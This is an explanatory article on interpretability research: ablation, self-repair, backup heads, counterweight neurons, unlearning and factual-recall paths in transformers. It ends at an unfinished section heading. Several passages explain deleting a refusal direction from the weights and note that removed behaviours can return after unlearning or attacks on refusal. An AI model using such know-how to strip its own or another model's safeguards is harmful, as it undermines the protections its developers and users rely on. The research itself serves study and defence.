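# Why localized edits often fail to remove knowledge and behaviours from neural networks

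## What it means to store, edit and remove something in a network

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, and no index shows which weights carry a given fact. Developers want to remove specific things from finished models, such as a person's address, a copyrighted passage, instructions for growing a pathogen, or a tendency to comply with certain requests. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted texts would solve most of these cases, but few can afford it. A localized edit is cheaper and changes only the few parts of the network that seem responsible. Such edits often look successful at first but fail later, when the fact reappears under a different wording or after a little more training.

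### How a transformer completes a sentence

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) studies how models complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the correct next word is "German". A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the study). Each layer adds something to the vector, and the running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. Later layers have access only to what the stream holds by then, so the parts of the network affect one another only through it.

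Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head carries information between positions: a head at "is" can draw on the vectors at "Merkel" or "tongue" and add something it computes from them. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a block of simple units called neurons) works on one position at a time. If $a_\ell$ stands for the summed output of the heads in layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the output of the MLP layer, the stream $z$ at one position grows like this:

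$$z_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Hochman and colleagues summarize earlier research that divides how a network answers a question about a person, such as Merkel's mother tongue, into three stages. Attention heads in the first layers gather the name into its last token, "Merkel". MLP layers in the lower part of the network then add attributes of the person to the residual stream at that position. Finally, attention heads at the end of the prompt retrieve the requested attribute, her mother tongue.

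The next word depends on the stream at the last position, the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. After the final layer the model compares that vector with a stored vector $u$ for every word in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, the word's logit, and a standard formula (softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. A lead of three points makes a word about twenty times as probable as its rival. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too:

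$$\text{logit}(\text{German}) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(z_0 + \sum_{\ell}(a_\ell + m_\ell)\Big)\cdot u_{\text{German}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a scaling factor and $z_0$ is the vector the position started with. With $\sigma$ held fixed, we can calculate how many points each layer adds to or subtracts from the score for "German". *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to study a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind. Some layers subtract points from the word that ends up with the highest score.

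### Ablation, direct effect and total effect

Researchers study what a component does by ablating it, which means removing its contribution during a run and observing the output. They have to replace the component's output with some other value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is".

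These choices remove different things. Zeroing removes everything the component adds, including a constant part that later layers rely on, so the damage may come from the unusual residual stream those layers receive and have little to do with Merkel. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the prompts, which *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives as an argument for them. If every prompt in the set asks for somebody's mother tongue, the mean still encodes that a language comes next and loses only which language. But a mean can also be a state the network never produces. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) repeats the example of two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre, which the pair never reaches on any input.

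The choice of replacement values can decide the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components that its method had picked out for a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3 percent when they were resampled values. Most of what a model adds at a position works against the word it finally predicts, so zeroing the other components also removes much of what opposes the prediction. When the paper instead replaced the picked components, the three kinds of replacement gave results within seven points of one another. On this evidence, claims that certain components are sufficient for a prediction deserve more suspicion than claims that they are necessary.

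An ablation also has a direct and a total effect, which can differ widely. The direct effect is the change in the output when one component's contribution changes and every other component keeps its value from the intact run. The total effect is the change in the output when later components also respond to the altered stream. Consider an MLP layer that adds "German" to the stream at "Merkel". Ablating it has no direct effect on the answer, because the answer comes from the last position and only attention heads can carry information there. The total effect may still be that the model loses the answer. McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern even among layers at the last position. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while ablating the very last layers had almost no effect beyond the direct one.

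Removing something can also have a larger direct effect than total effect. In a toy model from the same study, the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is zero while $x$ is present and takes on the original value of $x$ when $x$ is removed. If $x$ is 5, removing it has a direct effect of −5 and a total effect of 0. Real models partly compensate in this way, which is known as self-repair.

### What a localized edit changes

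Unlike an ablation, which lasts for one run, an edit stays in the model. In the smallest case, an engineer fixes the output of a single attention head at its average for all future prompts, so that the head no longer distinguishes Merkel from Gates. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) applies such replacements to heads and MLP layers to shrink a model to the parts one task needs. There too, zeros did more damage than averages, and a model shrunk with zeros had to keep more components to perform well.

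An edit can also rewrite a weight matrix. Suppose the last matrix $W$ of an MLP layer receives an internal pattern $k$ whenever the prompt is about Merkel, and so adds the vector $Wk$ to the stream. To make it add a different vector $v$, perhaps one that favours "French", set

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Now $W'k = v$, and any pattern at right angles to $k$ produces the same output as before. The outputs for patterns that overlap with $k$ shift in proportion to the overlap, which is one way an edit about Merkel can also change what the network outputs about other politicians.

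The third target is a direction, a unit vector $r$ in the space of the residual stream along which the network may represent a concept or behaviour, such as whether to refuse a request. Deleting it means subtracting from each stream vector $h$ the part that lies along $r$:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$$

An engineer can build the same deletion into the weights by replacing every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - r r^{\top} W$. This edit changes nearly every layer, but it is local in the sense that it removes only one dimension out of thousands. A behaviour may depend on one direction even if no single head or layer controls it.

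### Four ways for a network to hold a fact

Suppose that "German" wins whenever its logit reaches 6 points, and that in the intact model it reaches 10.

In concentrated storage, one MLP layer supplies all ten points. In distributed storage, ten components supply one point each. In redundant storage, two groups of components can each supply ten points on their own, and a later head delivers ten points whether it receives ten or twenty. When knowledge is blocked, the MLP layer still supplies its ten points, but an edit has made a later component subtract ten, so the fact is in the weights but does not reach the output.

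| | One part removed | Many parts removed together | Brief retraining afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | The answer fails if the part is the right one; otherwise nothing happens | The answer fails if the set includes the right part | The fact returns only if the new data contain it, at about the pace of a new fact |
| Distributed | The logit drops from 10 to 9 and the answer stands | The answer fails once five parts are gone | The fact returns quickly if several parts remain, since training need only strengthen them |
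| Redundant | Nothing changes, not even the logit | The answer fails once both groups are damaged | After damage to one group there is nothing to restore; after the loss of both, as for concentrated storage |
| Blocked | Removing the storing layer changes nothing visible; removing the block brings the answer back | The answer returns if the set includes the block and spares the storing layer | The fact returns quickly, possibly from data that never mention it |

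These predictions are for clean cases, and two complications matter in practice. First, the ten distributed parts might work in sequence, each transforming the output of the one before. Removing any one of them would then break the answer, and a researcher who ablated them one at a time could mistake each for the place where the fact is stored. Hochman and colleagues found something close to this in real models, where most facts needed several layers in sequence. Second, storage of the same fact can be both distributed and redundant, since they also found alternative sets of layers for most facts.

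Retraining is the other complication. A model that has lost the fact about Merkel's mother tongue may still store the fact that she governed Germany, and brief retraining can rebuild the first from the second. Quick relearning therefore suggests that something remained, but its speed needs to be compared with that of a model that never had the fact.

Redundant storage is a case of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which several causes act and each would have been enough alone. Mueller takes his example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it. Taking away one throw at a time therefore makes no difference, which seems to show that neither rock did anything. Ablating components one at a time can mislead in the same way. When several parts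 each suffice, removing any one of them changes nothing, so a null result does not show that the part played no role.

Removing parts in combination could solve this, but there are soon too many combinations to test. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads but 523,776 pairs of heads, and triples and MLP layers add many more combinations. Mueller proposes testing in both directions: ablating a component where it is active, and forcing it to be active where it normally is not, to see whether it can produce the behaviour alone. In July 2024 he noted that nobody had yet demonstrated the perfect two-rocks case in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. This is the distributed row of the table, where ablating a component lowers the logit but may not change the answer.

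### Three aims that go by the name of removal

Removing a fact from a model can mean that the model no longer produces it in answer to ordinary questions. It can also mean that no prompt can elicit the fact, even one that rephrases, translates or disguises the question. Or it can mean that the weights no longer encode the fact, so that even someone who has the weights and can retrain the model cannot recover it.

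Success at the modest aim is weak evidence of success at the harder ones. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning (further training or editing meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest), Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe models that failed on a full question from the forgotten material but answered correctly when the prompt contained only part of it. They separate methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended only to suppress its expression, and conclude that many of the first kind in fact only suppress it. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) use three levels, similar but not identical to the aims above: suppressed behaviour, weakened internal traces of the knowledge, and true forgetting. The middle level describes the inside of the model, whereas resistance to clever prompting describes what an outsider can achieve.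 A strong enough block can provide that resistance while leaving the knowledge fully intact.

The right aim depends on who might attack the model. Ren and colleagues give filtering harmful knowledge as an example of a task for which suppressing the output may be enough, whereas Shankar and colleagues hold that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, which they say none of the methods they reviewed achieves. The disagreement between the two surveys mostly disappears once we consider who has the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet and controls every query can accept a block that withstands prompts. If anyone can download the weights, the protection depends on how hard the block is to remove by further training.

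Even after a fact is erased from the weights, a model may still answer correctly about it. A model trained on nothing about Merkel's childhood might still answer "German" because the name sounds German. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model trained without certain data can still give partly correct answers about them, so the lowest possible score on questions about the removed data is not always the right target. They propose reserving the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of an exactly specified set of training data, judged against a model trained without it, and using other words for refusal, suppression and editing. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) also identifies two distinct problems that are both called "unlearning".

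Yoon and colleagues point to a further difficulty in deciding what the fact includes, which no choice of method resolves. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, they ask, should it also avoid the statement that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France? The same question arises for Merkel's nationality, her birthplace and the language of her speeches. Whoever orders the removal has to decide what it covers before anyone can test whether an edit has succeeded.

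## Why ablating a few components often changes little

Removing one or two of the components that produce an answer often changes the output very little, for two reasons. When storage is distributed, many components contribute to the answer, so removing any few of them leaves most of the contributions in place. Later components may also offset part of the loss, which is called self-repair. Most evidence about where a model stores something comes from ablations, so both effects can lead an editor to change the wrong part of the model.

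### Ten heads and one answer

Suppose ten attention heads each add 0.4 to the logit of the right answer, "German", for a total of 4.0, while the logit of "French" is 2.0. The margin between the two answers is then 2.0. If an ablation removes $k$ of the heads and changes nothing else, the margin falls to $2.0 - 0.4k$. The model still answers "German" after losing any four heads. The two answers tie when five are removed, and the model answers "French" when six are removed.

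If other components compensate for 70 percent of each loss, each removal lowers the margin by 0.12 points instead of 0.4, and six removals leave a margin of 1.28.

| Heads removed | Margin without self-repair | Margin with 70 percent self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.40 |
| 6 | −0.4 | 1.28 |

An engineer who ablated the heads one at a time and checked only the model's answer would conclude in both cases that none of the ten matters. Measuring the margin would show each head's full 0.4-point contribution in the middle column, but less than a third of each head's contribution in the right-hand column. Editing a direction that all ten heads write along would avoid this problem by removing all their contributions at once.

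### What two ablations show that one cannot

Let $L(A)$ be the fall in the margin when component $A$ is ablated, and $L(A,B)$ the fall when $A$ and $B$ are ablated together. The interaction of the two ablations is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

$$I(A,B) = L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

Three simple cases show how to read it. In the last two, the answer is worth ten points.

| | $L(A)$ | $L(B)$ | $L(A,B)$ | $I(A,B)$ |
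|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the ten heads, no self-repair | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Either component can supply the answer alone | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| $B$ needs the output of $A$ to supply the answer | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

A positive interaction indicates redundancy. When only one component is ablated, the other compensates, so the loss appears only when both are ablated and the single effects don't account for it. The interaction in the last row is negative because either ablation alone destroys the whole answer, and adding the single effects counts the same damage twice.

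Components can look redundant because of how an engineer measures the effect of removing them. Suppose ten attention heads each add to the model's margin in favour of the right answer. Removing three of them leaves the answer right, as does removing a different three, but removing all six makes it wrong. If the engineer scores each run only as right or wrong, the two groups look redundant. Measuring the change in the margin shows that their contributions add up, with no interaction.

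Pairs are also not enough. If three components can each supply the answer alone, every single ablation and every pair leaves it intact, and all the pairwise interactions are zero. The redundancy appears only in the interaction of all three, which again subtracts everything that the smaller combinations already explain:

$$I(A,B,C) = L(A,B,C) - L(A,B) - L(A,C) - L(B,C) + L(A) + L(B) + L(C)$$

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and more than 17 million groups of four. Testing a combination means running the model on every prompt in a test set, so testing all the triples on 300 prompts takes about 146 million runs. The model also has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form about 679 million pairs. Researchers therefore have to guess which combinations are worth testing.

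### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of self-repair comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which set out to explain how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the model scored the right name 3.56 points higher than the other on average and preferred it in 99.3 percent of cases.

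Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences that followed the same template but contained three unrelated names. This preserved the sentence's grammar but removed the information about which name occurred twice. They then worked backwards from the output, looking for the heads that affected it directly, then for the heads that affected those, and so on. They found 26 heads that account for most of the model's performance on the task. Some detect that "John" has already occurred. Others keep later heads from attending to the repeated name. Three "name movers" in layers 9 and 10 then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two further heads lower the score of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues speculate may protect the model from confident mistakes.

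When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the model did better than expected because several other late heads, which contribute little to this task in the intact model, began to copy the right name. They called these heads backup name movers. They found a similar pattern among the MLP layers, which they did not study in detail. The model could still do the task without any single MLP layer except the first, but failed when they removed all the others together. The MLP result alone could mean either that the layers can replace one another or that each adds a small part of the total.

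In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the backups more closely on their own set of sentences. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 points. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, as expected if the heads are redundant.

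Their method also avoids testing most combinations of components. The researcher names a set of components already known to matter, here the three name movers, then ablates each of the other 141 heads twice, once with the name movers intact and once with them ablated. The researcher ranks the heads by how much larger their effect is when the name movers are ablated. This increase is the sum of all interactions between a head and the named set, including those among three or four heads, so the researcher doesn't have to measure each one separately. The method takes 284 evaluations of the test set, including two shared baselines, compared with nearly half a million to test all triples.

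The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, while the best score computed from the intact model did so 67 percent of the time. Gong and colleagues also tried 16 other trios of heads, chosen from 5,000 because they sat at similar depth and removing them did similar damage. Starting from these trios, the ranking identified the backups no better than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The evidence beyond this task is weaker. Across twelve tests on four kinds of behaviour, the growth score agreed with an independent measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a starting set, so researchers must still do the full search for a fact whose main components nobody has found.

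### The Hydra effect in a larger model

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and choosing between two names is a narrow task. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in DeepMind's 32-layer Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they replaced one whole layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. They then measured how this changed every later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top word.

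"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) gives examples of removing an attention layer that had contributed a lot to the right answer. Attention layer 20, a later layer, then contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper names this effect after the monster that grows new heads, but notes that the comparison is loose because the later layer usually makes up for only part of the lost contribution.

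Late MLP layers that subtract points from the top word's logit also contributed to the recovery, because they subtracted fewer after the ablation. Both responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 percent of the lost points, the figure used in the ten-head example above. In places the response followed the loss closely, and at layer 23 the size of the removed contribution accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how later layers responded.

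After ablations in early layers, other attention layers did most of the compensating. By layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that subtracted less from the logit. The logit recovers in both cases, but an MLP layer subtracting less is very different from a second head copying the answer.

Dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training and so rewards spare capacity, is not necessary for self-repair. According to McGrath and colleagues, Wang's group had suspected that dropout produced the backup heads, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it and still showed self-repair. McGrath's group conjectures instead that training itself might occasionally break components and so favour networks that tolerate the loss.

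### Self-repair on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath's group removed whole layers at once. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, an open model, they used a million tokens from its own training data, and they repeated the analysis on GPT-2, LLaMA and other Pythia models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect:

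$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 points and its ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many late heads showed self-repair in every model family, but not at a fixed rate like the 70 percent in the example. The amount varied between heads and, for the same head, varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the logit rose above its original value after the ablation. For some heads with large direct contributions, the size of the contribution was almost no use for predicting the effect of ablating them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have one clear mechanism.

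They did identify two partial mechanisms, and the simpler one involves no other head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a scaling factor, the $\sigma$ in the logit formula, which grows with the vector's length. This step is known as LayerNorm. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the network usually shortens the vector. The divisor falls from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, and every remaining contribution grows:

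$$\text{logit}' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$$

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the ablation removes 0.5, and the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ of LayerNorm's scale before and after ablation is 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21. The rescaling has restored more than half of the loss without any change in later components. Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio on the words where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most. It exceeded one on 91 percent of those words with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. The effect also appeared for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, which have no heads or neurons after them. By a measure that Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough guide, LayerNorm restored about 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

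An editor who tracks only the correct word's logit would overestimate how much this part of self-repair protects the answer, because the competing word's logit grows as well. If the logit for "French" stood at 13, rescaling would raise it to 13.26, and the margin would be 1.53 instead of 1.5. Rescaling multiplies the margin by a positive number, so it can't restore the correct answer once another word has a higher logit.

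The other mechanism resembles the one in McGrath's MLP layers, but at the level of individual neurons. Rushing and Nanda describe a head that adds $x$ points to a logit and a later neuron that responds by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net gain of $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the other $0.7x$ looks like repair. They call such neurons erasure neurons, and in most cases a few of them accounted for much of the erasure. In LLaMA-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the most responsive neuron alone offset at least 10 percent of one head's contribution in over 40 percent of cases. Which neurons responded most depended on the text. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 percent of the words they examined, so the erasure neurons found on one prompt are a poor guide to those on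 another.

### Backups and counterweights

An erasure neuron is active before any ablation, while a backup stays idle until it is needed, but the ordinary ablation test gives the same result for both. Suppose a head $A$ adds 0.4 points to the margin, and $C$ is a later component. If $C$ is an idle backup, it adds nothing while $A$ is intact and 0.28 points once $A$ is ablated. If $C$ instead offsets $A$, as an erasure neuron does, it subtracts 0.28 points while $A$ is intact and nothing once $A$ is ablated. In both cases, ablating $A$ lowers the margin by 0.12 points, which is 70 percent self-repair.

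| Fall in the margin after ablating | $A$ | $C$ | $A$ and $C$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ is an idle backup | 0.12 | 0 | 0.40 | +0.28 |
| $C$ is a counterweight | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.12 | +0.28 |

Even the interaction is the same, so a positive value does not prove that the network holds a spare copy of the answer. The cases differ in two other entries in the table. Ablating a counterweight alone raises the margin, and ablating it together with $A$ does no more damage than ablating $A$ alone.

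Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like self-repair mostly comes from counterweights. They varied the strength of the intervention because an ordinary ablation gives only one measurement, which cannot distinguish a component that switches on after a failure from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

In one study, researchers gave true and false statements to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and measured how strongly each model favoured the right verdict. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the claimed attribute, for example that Merkel's mother tongue is German or that it is French. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Setting these neurons to the values they take on the opposite statement cut the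 verdict's total strength by 53 to 57 percent. Even with these largest contributors changed, the models that the researchers checked in detail still answered correctly.

If a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, the dose $\lambda$ sets it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it sits midway between its values for the two statements, and at −1 it takes its value for the opposite statement. Any ablation sets the neuron to some value and so corresponds to some dose $\lambda$, but the researcher hasn't chosen that dose. If a neuron has activation 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, replacing it with zero gives a dose of −1.5, which removes the evidence that the statement is true and also pushes the neuron beyond its value for the false statement. The same replacement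 can be a mild dose on one pair and a very large one on another. Mean ablation reached doses of about 5 on pairs whose activations hardly differed. This could explain part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, although nobody has tested it on their data.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured what other neurons and attention-head directions later in the network contributed to the verdict at each dose. To get one direction's contribution, they swapped its value for the one it takes on the partner statement and recorded the fall in the margin. Within the natural range, the contribution followed an approximately straight line:

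$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ measures how the direction responds to the core neurons, and "own" is the direction's contribution at the midpoint. A direction with a negative slope is called a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core signal weakens. One with a positive slope is called a relay, because it passes the signal on. For one Gemma neuron, the fitted line gives a contribution of about −0.85 in the intact model, −0.20 at the midpoint and +0.46 when the core takes the opposite value. This neuron already pushed against the verdict in the intact model, and it gradually stopped doing so as the core signal faded.

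Of 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers had selected directions whose weights raise or lower words about truth and falsehood, so the 52 counterweights don't show that most of the network opposes itself. The fitted lines also predicted responses at doses left out of the fits, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core neuron's output tended to have steeper slopes. The model's weights therefore partly predict which components will seem to compensate, but not whether they will be counterweights or relays.

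The same approach gave mixed results for Wang's circuit in GPT-2 small. Two of the three name movers served as the core, and ten heads in later layers could respond to them. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and five of these were backup name movers. The steepest slope, seven times the next, came from a head that Wang's group had already found to lower the right name's score. Two other backup name movers showed no measurable response. The last head, which also lowers the right name's score, responded nonlinearly until the researchers also controlled the strongest head, and then it responded linearly.

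### Which earlier conclusions survive

The ablation results still hold. Chinchilla 7B loses about 30 percent of what a middle attention layer adds when that layer is removed, however we explain the recovery of the other 70 percent, and single ablations understate what components contribute. But there is now less support for the idea that networks contain components that detect failures and switch on in response. McGrath's group had already traced much of the recovery to MLP layers subtracting less, and Rushing and Nanda warned that many cases of recovery might be by-products of pushing a model into states it never normally reaches.

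The LayerNorm effect also holds up, although Ahmad and colleagues calculate that it accounts for at most 4.5 percent of the responses they audited. Their intervention replaces one signal with another and often leaves the length of the final vector unchanged, whereas deleting a signal tends to shorten it. They say that studies which delete components still need to control for rescaling. When Gong's group held the scaling factors fixed, the backup heads in GPT-2 small kept about 80 percent of their growth, so rescaling alone cannot explain that growth.

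The case against backups is weaker than the word "counterweight" suggests, because the definition covers any component with a negative slope, including one that supports the answer throughout. One Mistral neuron contributes almost nothing to the verdict in the intact model, about 0.1 points at the midpoint and almost 0.2 when the core takes the opposite value. It meets the definition of a counterweight, but when an editor removes the core neurons, it behaves exactly like an idle backup. The backup heads in GPT-2 small look similar. Together they added 0.57 points before anyone removed the name movers, and Rushing and Nanda report that they copy names on ordinary text as well. They are therefore less idle than their name implies, but they can still supply part of the answer by themselves.

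When Ahmad and colleagues tested doses between those they had fitted, a curve through the same points predicted the results better than the straight line did. This supports the view that the components they measured respond smoothly rather than switching on suddenly, but it does not establish the exact relationship between dose and response. They studied only one verdict task in detail and one circuit in a small model, and they do not rule out components that activate only after a failure. They suggest that counterweights also explain why behaviours partly return after unlearning or after an attack on refusal, but say they have not tested this.

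To remove an answer, one needs to know whether the component that compensates for an ablation is a backup, which can supply part of the answer, or a counterweight, which suppresses it. Removing that component together with the first one distinguishes the two cases, whereas holding it at its original output after the first ablation lowers the margin in both. In GPT-2 small, removing name movers and backups together did far more damage than their separate effects predict, which points to real spare capacity, and Hochman's group found alternative sets of layers for most facts in larger models. If the joint removal does extra damage, the compensating component has to be removed too. If it does not, the rest of the answer comes from somewhere else, and removing the counterweight while other contributors remain would make the answer stronger.

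## Several routes to the same fact

The backup heads in GPT-2 small copy a name from the prompt, but the prompt about Merkel doesn't contain her mother tongue, so the network has to recall it from its weights. Much of this recall happens at the position of her name, before the late attention heads deliver an answer, and the network may have backups there too.

### From the name to the answer

Much of the evidence for the three-stage account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and as many for GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). In a window of adjacent layers, they blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier words. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability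 of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 percent. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject.

To see what information about the subject the network had represented by then, Geva and colleagues scored the vocabulary against the residual stream at the name's last token, as the model does after its final layer. They measured the share of the 50 top-scoring words that also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share approached one half in the upper layers. It fell by about 88 percent when they zeroed ten consecutive early MLP layers, and by less than 30 percent when they zeroed attention layers instead.

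Attention layers do most of the readout. In 68 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's update at the last position had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31 percent for MLP layers. Just before such an update, the answer ranked about 1,000th among the words that the subject's vector favoured, so the heads select it from many candidates. Some heads may also store the fact in their own weights, which erasing an early MLP layer would not change. In 30 percent of these readouts in GPT-2, and 39 percent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link the subject's name to the answer.

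Other studies support this account fairly well, though the components that matter in early layers vary between models. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the blocking experiment on English and non-English prompts and found that the information reached the last position in layers 10 to 20 for both. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and found that early attention layers matter more in most Qwen models than in most GPT and LLaMA models.

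However, Choe and colleagues' two tests of attention gave conflicting results. When they scrambled the subject's name in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring the original output of an early attention layer recovered much of the right answer's probability. But disrupting the attention layer where this effect was most concentrated removed only 8 percent of it, compared with 84 percent for an MLP layer. Other components may be able to do that attention layer's work, and Choe and colleagues suggest that information takes other paths through attention. Blocking five consecutive early attention layers did have a large effect. Each model's results rest on 100 prompts. One small LLaMA model behaved like the Qwen models, so the difference may not be due to model family.

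### Finding a path for "German"

Hochman and colleagues avoid choosing between attention and MLP by treating each layer as one step. They look for a set of layers that is enough to process the name "Angela Merkel" so that the model answers "German", but is no longer enough if any layer is dropped.

The first operation, called lock, takes the vector at the name's position after layer $\ell$ and feeds it unchanged to all later layers at that position. If the model still answers "German", it needed no further processing of the name. If the vector is locked too early, the model continues with a generic word such as "The". For this prompt, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which locking preserves the answer.

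The isolate operation tests whether the model needs all the layers before that. It uses a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". The first chosen layer receives the embedding of Merkel's name before any layer has processed it, and each later chosen layer receives the output of the chosen layer before it. The layers in between receive the vectors from the Gates prompt, so anything that later positions read from them concerns Gates. If the model still answers "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name.

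The search then builds a path by jumping as far ahead as it can. A jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails, because the model answers "English". The furthest jump that works lands on layer 4, and the furthest from there lands on layer 8. The search stops when the last chosen layer passes the lock test or when the search reaches layer 9. To find an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues run the search again without the layer 9 limit, so the path may end anywhere in the network.

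They ran both searches on 2,000 prompts per model from CounterFact, a collection of prompts about facts, using only prompts that the model completed correctly with a one-token answer.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B, main path | LLaMA 3.1 8B, alternative | Qwen3 8B, main path | Qwen3 8B, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean position of the last layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Mean path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
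| Prompts where the alternative differs from the main path | | 80.1% | | 82.7% |
| Prompts that fail when later layers receive only the path's final vector | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

In most cases, no single layer holds the whole process. In Qwen, 79 percent of the main paths skip at least one layer. Only a third do in LLaMA, so the typical path there is roughly the first five layers.

The last row of the table shows that a path does more than produce one good vector. When Hochman and colleagues gave later layers the path's final vector and filled all the earlier layers with Gates's data, LLaMA lost the answer on 44.5 percent of its main paths. The model also uses the name's vector at later words in the prompt while it is still processing that vector. In half of LLaMA's main paths and four fifths of its alternatives, at least one path layer had to pass information about Merkel directly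 to later positions.

They also joined the beginning of a main path to the end of the alternative path for the same prompt. For 35.4 percent of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8 percent in Qwen, at least one such hybrid worked. Some layers can therefore continue from an intermediate state that another sequence of layers produced.

### Several routes may share one copy

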